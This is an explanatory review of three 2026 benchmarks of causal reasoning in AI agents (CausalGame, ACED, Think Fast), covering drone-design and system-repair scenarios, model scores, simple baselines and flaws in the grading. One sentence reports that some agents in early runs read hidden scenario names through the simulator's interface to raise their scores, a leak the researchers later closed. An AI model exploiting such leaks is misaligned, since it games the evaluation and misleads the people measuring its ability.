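The blicket detector is reliable and shows the player everything that happens. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models in 14 scenarios where the evidence is misleading. The model designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect parts such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submits one design. The program then tests that design on 1,000 drones, and in most scenarios the model wins if at least 75% survive.

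Most of the scenarios belong to two families. In the antenna scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help enemies find the drone, and a fully intact one adds 75 percentage points to the chance of detection. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected so that storms destroy it. But the records cover only surviving drones, most of which have damaged antennas, and this selection bias can lead the agent to strengthen the antenna. In the deployment-zone scenarios, the zone determines both the drone's altitude and the level of electromagnetic interference, which is hidden at first. The interference causes the losses, so the best design adds shielding and a signal filter. Drones that fly low are lost more often, though altitude isn't the cause. A separate scenario has measurement error, which is larger in storms than in clear weather.

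The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with a calculated optimum of about 82% for the antenna scenarios and slightly less for the others. The gap varies by scenario. These are average survival rates in percent for agents that could experiment over several turns.

| Scenarios | Stated optimum | All 30 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna (6) | 82 | 72.0 | 80.8 (GPT-5.5, high reasoning) |
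| Deployment zone (6) | 80 | 63.2 | 72.6 (GLM-5.1) |
| Deployment zone, changed conditions (1) | 80 | 32.7 | 34.7 (GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning) |
| Weather noise (1) | 78 | 25.3 | 32.5 (GLM-5.2) |

The last two scenarios lower every model's average. In both, conditions change between the experiments and the final test, so the design that was best during the experiments can fail afterwards. An agent could reason perfectly about its own data and still fail unless something warned it of the change.

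The stated optimum also seems too low in some scenarios. In one antenna scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6%, ten points above the stated optimum. Each final test used 1,000 drones, so luck can't explain a difference that large. The models still have a lot of room for improvement, especially in the deployment-zone scenarios, but exactly how much is uncertain.

A high survival rate doesn't require causal reasoning, either. A simple baseline that gives every part maximum protection, without running any experiments, wins four of the six ordinary deployment-zone scenarios with about 78% survival. Most models did worse. In early runs, some agents read the hidden scenario's name through the simulator's interface, which raised survival by 18.5 points on average. The researchers closed this leak before collecting the main results.

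### Does competence require an explanation?

Chen and colleagues also graded explanations to separate understanding from luck. Language model judges compared the agent's final reflection and a summary of its actions with a description of the true mechanism. Causal reasoning was worth 11 of the 16 points: five for identifying the mechanism, four for exposing the misleading correlation, and two for giving a detailed and testable account.

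Few agents earned any of these 11 points. The researchers report that 5–7% of sessions earned credit, although other figures in the paper imply 8–13%. In the deployment-zone scenarios, only two sessions reached the highest survival tier, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. The researchers conclude that these agents succeeded by trial and error.

That is plausible, but a zero is weak evidence that an agent didn't understand the mechanism. The printed instructions tell agents to maximise survival and don't ask them to name a mechanism or a misleading correlation, so an agent might understand why its design works but report only that it does. At least one zero was also a grading failure. The judge wrote that it hadn't received the description of the true mechanism and gave no credit on any of the three causal items, as its instructions required whenever evidence was missing. Searching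 the judges' comments for the same complaint would show how many other sessions this affected.

The strongest evidence that explanations matter comes from agents whose designs had similar survival rates in the experiments (75–85%). On average, designs from agents whose explanations met all three causal criteria did three points better in the final test than in the experiments, while the other agents' designs did 4.5 points worse. Agents that could explain their designs seem to have been less likely to choose one because of a lucky batch.

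Still, requiring a stated explanation would be too strict. Preschool children can work out a blicket machine's rule before they can write a good report on it. A model can also produce a fluent explanation that played no part in its decision, and the same can happen with written reasoning steps.

An agent's choices can also show understanding. In one successful antenna session, GPT-OSS-120B first increased the antenna's protection and saw survival fall to 60%. It then removed the protection entirely, and survival rose to 85%. By contrast, in 9.7% of antenna sessions the agent tried a nearly unprotected antenna and then submitted a design with much more protection. The researchers also count it as a failure when an agent tries no more than two settings for some part, which happened in 74.4% of these sessions. This is less convincing evidence of failure, because controlled experiments also hold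 most parts constant.

Changing the conditions and asking for a prediction would test understanding more directly. Without storms, an unprotected antenna would stay intact, so the design that had worked best would no longer hide the drone. An agent that knew the mechanism could predict that survival would fall, while one that had only found good settings would have no reason to expect it. Action would still be the standard of competence, but the standard would be harder to meet by trial and error.

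### Getting the evidence and using it

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that shows more clearly where an investigation fails. Its main part, ACED-REPAIR, describes a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The agent can run 15 experiments on 400 units each before it recommends a fix. The variables have realistic names, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so an agent can't rely on what it knows about greenhouses.

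The program grades a fix by how much of the best possible improvement it achieves, and the passing score is 90%. In one greenhouse, irrigating 25.6 times a day instead of about 12 raises the yield of a typical unit from 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. A fix that raised it to 970 would achieve 280 of the possible 350 grams, or 80%, and would fail.

The agent must also give a causal account. It has to name a signal that tracks the hidden cause, list the signals correlated with the outcome only through confounding, and say whether each effective control helps or harms. A program checks each item, and the account passes if the average score is at least 80%. The prompt describes the grading criteria, unlike the printed CausalGame instructions.

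The program can grade every setting an agent tries as if it were the final answer, so the researchers could see how far each investigation got. The table gives the percentage of 54 test systems in which selected models reached each stage on their first run.

| Model | Tested an effective control alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
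|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Most failures happen before the agent has the evidence it needs. Across all 12 models, agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to isolate an effective control, while the GPT-6 models usually isolated one but then missed the right dose or a second control. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

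The second part of the benchmark, ACED-QUERY, gives the agent a specific causal question to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% of the main tasks right with the best of three agent designs, yet it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra did best on repairs but scored at most 77% on the questions. Success at one part is therefore weak evidence of success at the other, although the two parts also differ in their time limits and types of data.

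Agents also sometimes fail to use good evidence. In ACED-QUERY runs without a turn limit, 35% of the failed attempts had already produced strong evidence for the right answer. A language model judged which evidence was strong, and it agreed with a human on 85% of a sample.

In some of the repair problems, two controls work mainly in combination, as in the "both" rule of the blicket detector. GPT-6 Astra found a fix for these 61% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 3%. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those where a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another. In three of the subgroup cases, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the right policy for the subgroups but left out the fix for a second cause.

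Repairing a system doesn't always take much causal understanding, though. A short script fixed 51% of the systems, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 53% over three runs. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the dose. It had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, whereas the models saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they ran code on the earlier data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its fix rate rose from 50% to 65%, and the share of systems it both fixed and explained rose from 41% to 56%. So part of what looks like poor causal reasoning is poor record-keeping. The script gave poor causal accounts and never solved a system with two independent causes, so performance on those systems and the quality of explanations are better measures of causal competence than the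 overall fix rate.

### Choosing an intervention without written reasoning

In the causal task in *Think Fast* (2026), a language model must choose which variable to change in a fictional system to reach a goal, without running any experiments. The path from that variable to the goal has between 1 and 15 links. For example, if a valve fills a tank, the tank turns a wheel, and the wheel rings a bell, the path from the valve to the bell has three links.

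A model that can write out its reasoning can record each link in a causal path before moving to the next. If it can't, it has to follow the whole path within the fixed number of layers it runs before the first word of its answer. If accuracy falls as the path gets longer, this mainly shows how many links the model can follow without writing them down. Errors on paths of one or two links would be better evidence that it confuses causes with effects.

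Letting a model write out its reasoning on the same questions would separate the two problems. GPT-5.5's results on CLadder showed that a low score without written reasoning can greatly understate what a model can do. The choice of wrong options also matters, because if they have no connection to the goal, a model can find the right variable while ignoring the direction of every arrow. Including variables that the goal affects would catch this, since changing them would not bring about the goal.
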